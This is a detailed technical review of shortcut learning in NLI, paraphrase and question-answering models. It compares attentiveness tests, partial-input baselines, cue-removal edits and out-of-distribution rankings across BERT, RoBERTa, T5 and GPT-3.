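Elazar and colleagues summarise Srikanth and Rudinger's 2022 conclusion as "No reliance", which is stronger than the original wording. Srikanth and Rudinger asked whether a model can use the premise at all, and Elazar and colleagues asked how often it doesn't, but their results are close. In the 2022 study, the edits most similar to a premise swap are the 100 that change entailment or contradiction to neutral. RoBERTa-base got 77 of them right, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69 to 85. Elazar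 and colleagues measured the same model's attentiveness on MNLI at 73.4%. Both studies therefore found that it failed to respond to a new premise about a quarter of the time.

The similarity could be a coincidence, because the studies changed the premises in different ways and tested models trained on different data. If only the strength of the cues mattered, the SNLI model should have done worse, because RoBERTa-base scores about 70% from SNLI hypotheses alone but only 59.3% from MNLI hypotheses. Neither study measured both datasets with the same method. Srikanth and Rudinger edited no MNLI examples, and Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI because randomly paired SNLI sentences are too often related.

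Training length doesn't offer a simple explanation either. If longer training reduced reliance on hypothesis cues, as it does for word overlap, the models trained for ten epochs should have relied on them less than the one trained for two. But longer training might also give a model time to learn more of these cues, and neither study compared different training lengths.

CAT also excludes predictions of neutral, so it leaves out the examples on which Srikanth and Rudinger found the most serious failure. Its attentiveness scores could therefore understate reliance on hypothesis cues.

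### Cue strength and attentiveness across datasets

Elazar and colleagues also trained partial-input baselines on their datasets, so one can compare the strength of the cues with the behaviour of full-input models. The table below shows the best of the twelve partial-input models on each dataset. These models received only the hypothesis for NLI (or one of the two sentences in RTE), only the first sentence for paraphrase detection, and only the question for reading comprehension. The last column repeats the mean attentiveness of the ten models with complete scores. DuoRC is missing because the study gives no majority baseline for it.

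| Dataset | Best partial-input accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Gain (points) | Mean attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 58.6 | 55.8 | 2.8 | 94.1 |
| WANLI | 55.7 | 48.3 | 7.4 | 99.4 |
| RTE | 63.2 | 52.7 | 10.5 | 99.6 |
| QQP | 78.8 | 63.2 | 15.6 | 99.9 |
| MNLI | 61.7 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 98.5 | 33.4 | 65.1 | 98.6 |
| NewsQA | 96.8 | 28.8 | 68.0 | 99.3 |

The table shows no sign of a steady relationship between cue strength and reliance. If cue strength predicted reliance, attentiveness would fall steadily down the table, and the rank correlation between the last two columns would be close to −1. It is −0.11, or exactly 0 without the two reading datasets. However, seven datasets are too few for a precise estimate, and the order of scores between 98% and 100% means little.

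The same is true of different models on one dataset. On MNLI, some of the ten models are more accurate than others when given only the hypothesis, but the rank correlation between that accuracy and their attentiveness with the full input is only −0.09.

Elazar and colleagues conclude from their version of this comparison that models generally have high attentiveness when cues are weak, but may or may not use strong cues. PAWS is an exception to the first conclusion. Its first sentences contain almost no information about the label, yet BERT-large and both RoBERTa models scored below 86%. These models may not have learned how to classify unrelated sentences, as the previous section suggested. If so, a low attentiveness score doesn't always mean that a model is relying on a cue in the other part of the input.

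QQP is good evidence for their second conclusion, although one might doubt this because CAT only examines predictions of "paraphrase". If the cues in a single question all pointed to "not a paraphrase", CAT would never test them. But that is also the majority label in QQP, so a partial-input model can only beat the majority baseline by answering "paraphrase" and being right more often than wrong:

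gain = (right "paraphrase" answers − wrong "paraphrase" answers) / all examples

The gain of 15.6 points must therefore come from cues for the label that CAT does test. All ten models could have used these cues, yet nearly all their predictions of "paraphrase" changed when one question was swapped for a random one. Word overlap between the two questions may have been a better cue, since it strongly predicts the label in QQP and a random swap removes it. A model could leave a strong cue in one part of the input largely unused because the two parts together provide a stronger one, even if that is also a shortcut.

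MNLI's low scores could come from its strong hypothesis cues or from its lack of unrelated pairs. The swapped pairs that Elazar and colleagues added for T5-large both supplied unrelated pairs and weakened the cues. One could separate the two effects by making the new pairs only from hypotheses already labelled neutral. This would add many unrelated pairs but leave a word like "no" as strong a sign of contradiction as before.

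### The question-only baseline in reading comprehension

The 65-point gain on SQuAD 2.0 probably exaggerates how much the questions reveal. SQuAD 2.0 may therefore not be a clearer case of an unused cue than QQP, although that gain and every model's attentiveness of at least 97.6% make it look like one.

The question-only models received a random passage with the correct answer inserted. If the question is about a medieval king and the passage is about immune cells, the inserted answer will stand out. The model may be able to find it by looking for a phrase that doesn't belong, without using the question much. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the models used grammar as well as knowledge from pre-training.

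A comparison with ordinary accuracy supports this explanation. DeBERTa-large scored 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0 in the question-only setting and 89.6% with the real passages. On NewsQA, its score was 96.8% in the question-only setting and 66.0% with the real passages. All twelve models did better without the real passage on both datasets. If the questions contained cues strong enough for 98.5%, a full-input model could have learned the same cues and done at least as well. The real passage makes the task harder because it contains other names and dates that could answer the question.

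The 33.4% majority baseline for SQuAD 2.0 also looks too low. When Elazar and colleagues trained the twelve models on passages without questions, every model scored 50.1% or 50.2%. These scores would make sense if the models always predicted "no answer" and about half the test questions were unanswerable. With 50.1% as the baseline, the gain would be about 48 points instead of 65.

Kaushik and Lipton introduced this set-up in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018) and got almost the opposite result on the original SQuAD. They put the answers to all the relevant questions into one artificial passage, in random order, and filled the gaps with random words, so a model had to work out which answer belonged to its question. QANet, one of the best systems of the time, gave the exact answer to only 0.6% of questions, compared with 70.7% with the real passages. They concluded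 that SQuAD was unusually well designed.

Their baseline may be too hard, though. If a passage contained ten answers, picking one at random would be right 10% of the time, so QANet's 0.6% suggests that it often couldn't locate the answers among the random words. The two studies also used different versions of SQuAD, and the later models had much more pre-training. A fairer test would insert several plausible answers of the same type into an ordinary passage, such as five dates for a "when" question.

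The high attentiveness on SQuAD 2.0 also needs careful interpretation. BERT and similar models usually answer by marking part of the passage. After a swap, the original answer is rarely in the new passage, so these models could hardly repeat it even if they just picked a phrase that suited the question. Their scores are slightly below 100%, which suggests that Elazar and colleagues counted only "no answer" as a success. That test is more demanding, but the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 train models for it directly. The answer format can't fully explain the high scores, because the T5 models write out their answers and could repeat an old one, yet they scored at least 99.1%.

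SQuAD 2.0 adds little evidence that models leave strong cues unused, because the strength of its question cues is uncertain and its models could be expected to pass the attentiveness test. The QQP result does not have the problem of an inserted answer.

### Cues that need both parts of the input

A partial-input baseline can also miss cues. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2019 with code words split between premise and hypothesis, and with the last noun of real SNLI premises. To see what the noun contributed, they found the training examples that BERT represented most similarly to a test example. With only the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the nearest examples described boys who really were crying, and all were labelled entailment. When they added the noun "camera" from the premise, the nearest examples had premises about children near cameras and hypotheses about crying, and all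 were labelled contradiction.

The SWAG dataset is a practical example. Its makers selected wrong answers for each multiple-choice question that partial-input models and other simple classifiers could not easily reject. BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. The low gains for PAWS and WANLI in the table above therefore do not show how many cues those datasets contain in the combination of the two sentences.

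Feng and colleagues' noun experiment establishes that the cue exists in SNLI, but not that their full-input classifier used it. The extra 4.5 points of accuracy came from a different classifier, which they trained on only the hypothesis and one noun. CAT would not settle this either, because a random premise would usually remove the camera and so change the answer.

Srikanth and Rudinger tried to exclude such cues with their word-counting model, which scored 16% on the SNLI edits, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The score is low partly because they chose many examples that a word-counting model had already labelled correctly. The edits left the hypothesis unchanged, so the model was likely to repeat its original answer. The low score makes it unlikely that simple word counts solve the edited set, but RoBERTa could still have learned subtler patterns.

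### Finding a cue and then removing it

More recent work looks for individual cues and then checks whether a model uses them. The search can start from the model's own predictions. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) took a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and masked the words of an input one at a time, starting with the least important, until the predicted label changed. The words still unmasked just before the change became a candidate cue. They then measured how often the model gave the associated label when those words appeared in Adversarial NLI, a dataset people wrote to fool models.

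The model answered "contradiction" for 80.3% of the examples with "never" in the hypothesis and 55.0% of those with "not". It also answered "neutral" for 64.1% of the examples with "soon", a cue the researchers had not seen reported before. These percentages don't establish that the words caused the answers, because some hypotheses with "never" are contradictions. The model performed worse than usual on examples with each of these words, but the researchers say they had no way to validate the shortcuts they found.

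The UNMASK procedure, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, adds that missing check by editing the cue out of the input. A language model proposed 625 surface patterns for MNLI. Removing duplicates and faulty patterns left 172, and statistical tests and a final ranking reduced these to ten. For each of the ten, the table gives the odds ratio, which measures how strongly the cue is associated with its label, and the frequency, which is the share of examples with that label that contain the cue. It also gives the average change in BERT's probability for the label after an edit removed the cue.

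| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Frequency (%) | Change after removal (points) | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5 | −15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| More than 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7 | −13.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2 | −11.4 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6 | −7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
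| Word like "never" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4 | −8.6 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1 | −11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0 | −6.7 | BERT |
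| Words like "all" and "none", with a negative in only one sentence | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

Across these ten cues, those with higher odds ratios do not tend to have larger effects on BERT (the rank correlation is about −0.3). The correlation between a cue's frequency and the size of its effect is about 0.7, so how often a cue appears in the training data may matter more than how reliable it is. This evidence is only suggestive, because several of the cues overlap. For instance, all three word-overlap cues are common and have large effects.

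Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last cue in the table as evidence that models don't always use a strongly correlated cue. It has the highest odds ratio, yet neither model met their criteria for using it. But the test may have had too few cases to detect a real effect, because the cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, or about 20 of the 5,000 examples in their sample. Removing it still lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than removing two of the cues that they count as used.

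When an example contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so each figure is an upper bound on the effect of one cue. An edit can also accidentally change the meaning of an example. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which also edits cues, measures both accuracy and changes towards the answer that the cue suggests. A model can depend on a cue and become less accurate without it, even if it does not simply follow the cue.

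Removing a cue from the training data and retraining tests whether a model can do without the cue, not whether the original model used it. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) studied a collection of real and fake news in which 99.2% of the real articles name the same news agency. Removing that name, along with duplicate articles and revealing topic labels, lowered a word-based classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 1.21 points. The retrained classifier could use the writing style of the sources instead, so the original may still have relied on the agency's name.

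On sentiment data, UNMASK found strong correlations that BERT did not depend on. Words such as "stupid" and "superb" had average odds ratios of about 5 in both film-review datasets, higher than most of the MNLI cues. But removing these words while keeping the sentiment changed the predicted probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 cues tested had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the model is meant to classify. A review that lost the word "stupid" still had to sound negative, so BERT could reach the same answer from the rest of the text.

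The RoBERTa results on MNLI show most clearly that one model can use a cue that another does not. RoBERTa passed the initial screening for all ten cues, but for three of the contradiction cues that BERT used, removing the cue changed RoBERTa's probability by less than 3 points in all three training runs. Both models were trained on the same MNLI examples, so those cues were equally strong in the data.

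## Whether different measures give the same answer

BERT and RoBERTa used different cues from the same MNLI examples, so a comparison between them depends partly on which cue a researcher tests. It can also depend on the kind of test. In question answering, researchers often judge how well a model generalises with an out-of-distribution test, which uses a dataset for the same task from a different source than the training data. In 2025, Štefánik and colleagues examined whether these tests rank models in the same order as direct measurements of how much the models rely on shortcuts.

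### Five shortcuts in ten models

The researchers compared ten models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and they trained the other five themselves. For each model they measured the shortcut drop, the relative fall in accuracy from questions that a cue solves to questions it does not. The table shows an invented example of each shortcut and the range of drops across the ten models.

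| Shortcut | What the model does | Example | Drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | Picks an answer close to a word from the question | "When did the bridge open?": the date nearest to "bridge" | 4.1–11.6 |
| Entity match | Picks the first name of the right type | "Who designed the bridge?": the first person in the passage | 1.1–3.7 |
| Keyword match | Picks an answer that shares rare words with the question | "What crosses the Tagus?": a phrase with "Tagus" in it | 0.2–3.6 |
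| Shared words | Picks an answer that contains words from the question | "Which bridge is oldest?": a phrase ending in "bridge" | 0.1–1.5 |
| Answer length | Expects an answer of a certain length, usually short | "Why did the bridge close?": "rust" instead of the full reason | 10.2–16.8 |

On average over the five shortcuts, the drop ranged from 3.61% for ELECTRA-large to 7.15% for BERT-base.

### Ranking the models with other datasets

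To compare two rankings, Štefánik and colleagues used Kendall's τ (tau). It checks every pair of models to see whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The table compares the ten models' accuracy on each dataset with their average rank on the five shortcuts. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the pair counts come from applying the formula to the published scores. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement, and they slightly reduce the denominator.

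| Test dataset | Same order | Opposite order | Tied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD, validation set | 37 | 6 | 2 | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 24 | 20 | 1 | 0.09 |

Štefánik and colleagues also give a τ of 0.87 for TriviaQA in one place, but their model scores produce the 0.81 shown here.

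SQuAD's validation set ranked the models by their reliance on these shortcuts far better than SearchQA or NaturalQuestions did, even though it comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test can therefore be less informative about them than an in-distribution one. The differences among the top four datasets are too small to matter, since NewsQA and SQuAD differ by a single reversed pair of models. With ten models, the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.25, so neither SearchQA nor NaturalQuestions is clearly better than chance.

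Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formats are the cause. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so these tests may mostly measure how well a model handles the format. Results from two versions of RoBERTa-base trained on SQuAD, one from Hugging Face and one from the researchers, support this for SearchQA. Their average drops were close (4.76% and 5.09%), as were their NewsQA scores, but on SearchQA one scored 24.3% and the other 16.2%.

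Random variation between training runs could also lower the correlations. *Measured or Real?* (2026) found this effect when it correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a model. The study of question answering has only one trained copy of most models, so it cannot separate this variation from real disagreement between the measures.

The choice of test matters most when choosing the single best model. The NewsQA results ranked the models well overall, but T5-large, which came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, had an average drop of 4.65%, which is 29% larger than ELECTRA-large's. (The paper's text puts the difference at 23%.)

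However, a cue in a test does not always distort the ranking of models. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers, using surface features such as negation, hedging and length. According to *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), a classifier given only these features could tell true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the most revealing answer pairs lowered the AUC to 0.528 and did not change the ranking of models.

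### Disagreement among the shortcuts

The scores don't support treating an average over five shortcuts as a model's general level of reliance. Question-word distance and answer length have the largest drops, but the rankings of the ten models on these two cues are almost unrelated (τ = 0.07). XLM-R-large, a multilingual model, had the smallest drop of the ten models for answer length and for shared words, but the largest for keyword match.

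Model rankings on the out-of-distribution tests mostly agree with the rankings for one of the cues. The AdversarialQA ranking has a τ of 0.82 with the ranking for question-word distance, but only 0.24 with the ranking for answer length. For NaturalQuestions, the τ with answer length is −0.47, so models that did better on NaturalQuestions tended to have larger drops for answer length.

Answer length also has a disproportionate effect on the average, accounting for 52% of the total drop across the ten models, and much of that may have nothing to do with shortcuts. When Mikula and colleagues compared models with human annotators in 2023, answer length was the only cue for which people found one group of questions considerably harder than the other. Most models had about the same drop as the humans. People may find it harder to decide where a long answer starts and ends. T5-large's average drop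 is 29% larger than ELECTRA-large's when answer length is included, but 17% larger when it is excluded.

The statistical method makes small drops hard to interpret. Mikula and colleagues report only the gap between the two groups' confidence intervals, and they calculate a probability of about 95% (0.975 × 0.975) that the true gap is at least as large. If a model gets about 85% of questions right, a sample of 800 has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the method subtracts about 5 points from the observed gap. The method reports any smaller gap as zero, and a reported drop of 1 point could come from an observed gap of about 6 points.

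This may help to explain why two studies got such different results for BERT-base on SQuAD. *Look to the Right* (2022) reports an F1 score, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, of 87.94 on questions that share at least one word with the passage and 67.11 on questions that share none, a relative drop of 24%. Štefánik and colleagues report a drop of 1.53% for shared words. They used software from Mikula and colleagues that splits questions by the number of words shared with the passage. Mikula and colleagues set the split at three shared words and generally required at least 1,600 questions in each group, so a few extreme cases could not form their own group. Štefánik and colleagues also scored answers differently, counting only exact matches.

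Mikula and colleagues trained each model once, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. They advise against saying that a model relies on one cue more than another when the two values are close.

### One model trained on six datasets

Štefánik and colleagues provide a second test of whether the dataset or the model matters more. They trained RoBERTa-large separately on each of the six datasets and measured its average drop. The table shows their results alongside those from *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020), which measured how many examples a model can solve with a cue alone. That paper used four restricted models: one saw only the question word (such as "when"), one saw no question, one was trained only on the passage sentence most similar to the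 question, and one was a very simple network.

| Training dataset | Average drop of RoBERTa-large (%) | Solved by at least one restricted model (%) | Solved by all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 | – | – |
| NewsQA | 3.09 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22 | 64.8 | 23.2 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 | – | – |

The average drop varied by 13.4 points across training sets, but by only 3.5 points across the ten models trained on SQuAD. The dataset therefore matters more than the model on this measure too. But as with MNLI in the attentiveness scores, this result depends on a few unusual datasets. The average drops for the other four training sets are within half a point of each other, much less than the difference between BERT-base and ELECTRA-large.

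The order of those four datasets is also unreliable. The average drop for RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD is 3.17% in this comparison but 3.93% in the appendix, a bigger difference than the one between AdversarialQA and NaturalQuestions. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but it mentions seven shortcuts in one place and five in another, so the two averages may cover different shortcuts.

Another problem is that Štefánik and colleagues measured every drop on SQuAD questions. RoBERTa-large trained on TriviaQA was therefore answering unfamiliar kinds of questions and probably got fewer right, which would make the same gap a larger relative drop. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mikula and colleagues used plain differences and also found that training on TriviaQA increased reliance on every cue they had identified in SQuAD. Of the alternative training sets, only AdversarialQA,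 whose questions people wrote to fool a SQuAD model, reduced reliance on every cue for which the SQuAD model's drop exceeded the human level. The two studies share software, test questions and some authors, so they are not independent.

Štefánik and colleagues tested 15 of the 60 possible combinations of ten models and six datasets: all ten models on SQuAD, and RoBERTa-large on the other five datasets. That is too few to calculate shares of variation, as one can for the attentiveness scores, or to tell whether TriviaQA would affect BERT or T5 as it affects RoBERTa-large.

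The number of cues in a dataset would not have predicted these results. NaturalQuestions has by far the most examples that all four restricted models can solve, but training on it gave about the same drop as training on SQuAD. TriviaQA has slightly fewer examples than SQuAD that at least one restricted model can solve, but training on it gave a drop almost five times as large. Wu and colleagues tested somewhat different cues, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

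A dataset's quality as a test can also differ from its quality as training data. TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts and one of the two worst for training. NaturalQuestions was the worst for ranking them, but training on it did little harm. Štefánik and colleagues found no explanation for the training results in dataset size, passage length or format.

### Shortcuts that the attentiveness test misses

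In the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT), every model scored at least 96.5% on the reading comprehension datasets SQuAD 2.0, DuoRC and NewsQA. The drops in the shortcut tests vary much more, mainly because the two measures test different cues.

Suppose a model answers "When did the bridge open?" with the date nearest to the word "bridge". With the real passage, it is wrong whenever another date is closer to that word than the correct one. The shortcut drop can detect this because it keeps every question with its own passage. CAT replaces the passage with a random one, which is unlikely to mention a bridge, so the model will probably no longer give its original answer, and so pass the test. CAT would detect a model that ignores the passage, but the five shortcuts in question answering all require the model to read it.

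The choice of datasets also contributes to the contrast. TriviaQA and SearchQA account for nearly all the unevenness in the shortcut drops, and neither was in the CAT study. NewsQA was in both studies and did well in both.

CAT has the same limitation in NLI, where Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on word overlap could do very well on CAT but fail on HANS. Published scores for four models trained on MNLI show that the two tests can favour different models. The HANS accuracies come from Tu and colleagues:

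| Model | Attentiveness on MNLI (%) | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 74.6 | 62.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| BERT-large | 64.3 | 71.4 |

Of the four models, BERT-base has the highest attentiveness and the lowest accuracy on HANS, so anyone choosing among them would reach a different conclusion with each test. Only two of the six pairs of models rank in the same order on both tests. The scores come from separate training runs in two studies, and four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

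WANLI ranked ahead of MNLI on both tests. In NLI, using a different measure therefore changed the ranking of the models but not the ranking of these two datasets.

### Cues that a second dataset exposes or shares

Testing a model on a second dataset can expose its reliance on a cue if the cue doesn't work there. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base to classify Urdu news articles as real or fake. The fake articles in the training dataset averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. In a second dataset, both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of these articles fake, although half were real.

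In a test within the first dataset, Haroon cut every article to 50 words and retrained the model, and its F1 score fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The small drop gave little sign of a problem, but it does not show that length was unimportant, because many fake articles were still longer than the typical real one after the cut. The retrained model could also have relied more on the articles' content.

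The failure on the second dataset doesn't prove that length was responsible, either. XLM-RoBERTa also gave nearly every article the same label when Haroon trained it on one English news dataset and tested it on another. It received only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article, and the training articles averaged 1,127 tokens, so it couldn't use much of the difference in length. A cue such as the publisher's style may have mattered more. Haroon tested one model with one random seed. Verma, who audited a different fake-news collection, cites Bozarth and Budak's earlier finding that rankings of fake-news classifiers depend strongly on how researchers evaluate them.

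If the second dataset contains the same cue, the test can miss a model's reliance on the cue or even reward it. Question-answering datasets share cues even though people made them in different ways. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) explains that SQuAD's question writers saw the passage containing the answer, so their questions share a lot of its wording, while the people who asked the NaturalQuestions did not know the answers. Even so, the model that Wu and colleagues trained on only the sentence most similar to the question could answer 51.9% of examples in SQuAD and 51.0% in NaturalQuestions.

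Models also seem to prefer the same shortcut on SQuAD and NaturalQuestions. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained models on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, and picking the only name of the right type. They then tested the models on questions where just one shortcut worked. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both did best where the answer was in the first sentence, whichever dataset they had trained on. RoBERTa did better than BERT where none of the shortcuts worked. Since the two have the same architecture, the researchers attribute this to their different pre-trained weights.

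Another measure in the same study gives a different order of shortcuts for one of the four combinations, RoBERTa on SQuAD. Shinoda and colleagues estimated how much information a model needs to learn a dataset that only one shortcut can solve, where a lower figure means easier learning. RoBERTa needed 3.73 kilobits for the most similar sentence and 4.22 for the first sentence, although it had preferred the first sentence when both shortcuts were available.

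Shared cues can also make a method for reducing shortcuts look more successful than it is. Mikula and colleagues tried to reduce BERT-base's reliance on question-word distance with confidence regularisation, which trains a model to be less certain about examples that a deliberately biased model can solve. The average F1 score on three other datasets rose by 2.8 points, including 7.5 points on NaturalQuestions, but the gap due to that cue grew by 1.1 points. Repeating the training questions from the under-represented group was the only method that reduced reliance on every cue they targeted. It lowered the average F1 score on the other datasets by 0.45 points, so a researcher comparing only out-of-distribution scores would have chosen confidence regularisation.

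## Language models that were never fine-tuned on the dataset

If a language model that was prompted, not fine-tuned on the dataset, relies on a shortcut, it may have learned the shortcut from the examples in the prompt, from earlier training that included the dataset, or from general patterns in pre-training text or instruction data.

When the same model is prompted on two datasets, a difference between its scores must come from the test inputs or the examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning produces a separate model for each dataset, as when Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and on WANLI, so differences in training can also affect the scores.

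### Attentiveness with and without examples

In 2023, Elazar and colleagues ran CAT on prompted versions of T5, Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. They varied the number of example sets in the prompt, with each set containing one example of each label. The table shows the results on MNLI.

| Model | Accuracy, no examples (%) | Attentiveness, no examples (%) | Accuracy, one set (%) | Attentiveness, one set (%) |
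|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.7 | 92.9 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Flan-T5-base | 73.5 | 66.5 | 71.4 | 48.6 |
| Flan-T5-large | 86.8 | 94.8 | 86.3 | 96.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 89.5 | 98.9 | 89.2 | 98.6 |
| T5-base | 85.6 | 76.6 | 40.1 | 51.4 |
| T5-large | 89.7 | 72.9 | 42.7 | 43.5 |
| T5-3B | 91.1 | 70.5 | 40.3 | 28.3 |

With three sets of examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose further, to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell to 62.0%. Every fine-tuned model scored higher on attentiveness except T5-1.1-base, which had barely learned the task.

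The low T5 scores with one set of examples mean much less. Those models got about 40% of MNLI right, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label, so the examples had mostly stopped them from doing the task. Flan-T5-base is more comparable to GPT-3 because it lost 18 points of attentiveness but only two points of accuracy.

GPT-3's high score without examples may also be inflated, because a tendency to answer "neutral" when uncertain would raise it. An accuracy of 53.7% is low enough that the model could be giving many such answers.

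On RTE and PAWS, every prompted model with a usable score stayed above 98%, with or without examples. The dataset therefore still matters, but the model matters more than it did after fine-tuning. In the two-way decomposition for MNLI and RTE alone, the dataset accounts for 91% of the variation among the ten fine-tuned models with complete scores, and the model for 4%. Among the seven models prompted without examples, the dataset accounts for 52% and the model for 24%. The prompt also matters, since GPT-3's score on MNLI varies by 31 points with the number of examples, about as much as the seven models' scores differ from one another.

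An appendix table gives much lower figures for GPT-3 on MNLI: 94.6% without examples, then 31.3%, 26.0% and 25.6% with one, two and three sets. The caption calls them ordinary accuracy, which can't be right, since GPT-3's accuracy rose over the same range. They would make sense if they counted only the swaps after which the model answered "neutral". With three sets, GPT-3 would then have changed its answer after 62% of swaps but given the correct new answer after only 26%, often moving between entailment and contradiction instead. This doesn't explain why the two tables also differ slightly on RTE, which has only two labels, but both tables show the same steep fall.

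On WANLI, which the appendix table also covers, GPT-3's score fell from 94.3% to 41.8% as examples were added, while its accuracy stayed at about 58%. Without examples, GPT-3 and the three Flan-T5 models scored within two points of each other on MNLI and WANLI. Fine-tuned models were about 25 points more attentive on WANLI than on MNLI, so most of that gap probably came from training on the two datasets rather than from the sentences in their test sets.

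### Earlier training on the same dataset

The developers of T5 had already trained it on the GLUE benchmark, which includes MNLI, so its results don't cleanly show how models behave without fine-tuning on MNLI. Prompted without examples, T5-large had an accuracy of 89.7% and an attentiveness of 72.9%, almost the same as the T5-large that Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI (89.3% and 71.5%). In the appendix table, the prompted T5 models were also 11 to 15 points less attentive on MNLI than on WANLI, as one would expect if they had learned to be inattentive from MNLI.

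Flan-T5-large's attentiveness score fell from 94.8% when prompted to 77.1% after fine-tuning on MNLI, so the fine-tuning seems to have made it ignore premises more often. Flan-T5-base's score rose from 66.5% to 81.8%. Training on MNLI can therefore raise or lower attentiveness, even within a model family.

GPT-3 may have seen the test examples during training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it included these datasets. Elazar and colleagues suggest contamination as a reason for GPT-3's low attentiveness. A model that had memorised the labels would do well on the original pairs, but it could not have memorised the random pairs that CAT creates.

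Memorisation fits the results with examples better than those without. If GPT-3 had memorised the MNLI labels, it would probably have got more than 53.7% right without examples, unless it needed them to recognise the dataset. Memorisation fits the WANLI results even less well, because attentiveness fell without any gain in accuracy. The examples themselves may also have lowered attentiveness, since MNLI has few unrelated pairs and a prompt drawn from it will rarely include one.

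Elazar and colleagues tried to repair GPT-3 by adding unrelated pairs labelled neutral to the prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-3 | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets of examples | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Four sets, half of the examples neutral | 78.1 | 69.3 |
| Three sets with unrelated pairs added | 66.4 | 76.7 |

The second row is a control for the larger share of neutral examples. Compared with this control, the unrelated pairs raised attentiveness by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 11.7. The balance of labels can't explain the lower accuracy, since the control did not lose any. The first row gives 66.2% where the main results give 62.0% for the same number of examples, so a difference of a few points here means little. The same idea worked far better in fine-tuning, where it raised T5-large's attentiveness to 99.7% without lowering accuracy.

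### Six shortcuts in the language models of 2024

CAT can't detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the two sentences, such as word overlap. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted models on six challenge sets, together called Shortcut Suite. Three come from HANS, one for each of its shortcuts: word overlap, continuous stretch and grammatical unit.

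The other three alter 3,000 ordinary MNLI examples without changing the correct label. One adds a statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, to see whether the negation makes the model more likely to predict contradiction. Another repeats a phrase such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence. The last rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

The table gives accuracy with no examples in the prompt. The three HANS columns cover only the items on which the shortcut fails.

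| Model | Ordinary MNLI (%) | Word overlap (%) | Continuous stretch (%) | Grammatical unit (%) | Negation (%) | Repetition (%) | Bible style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
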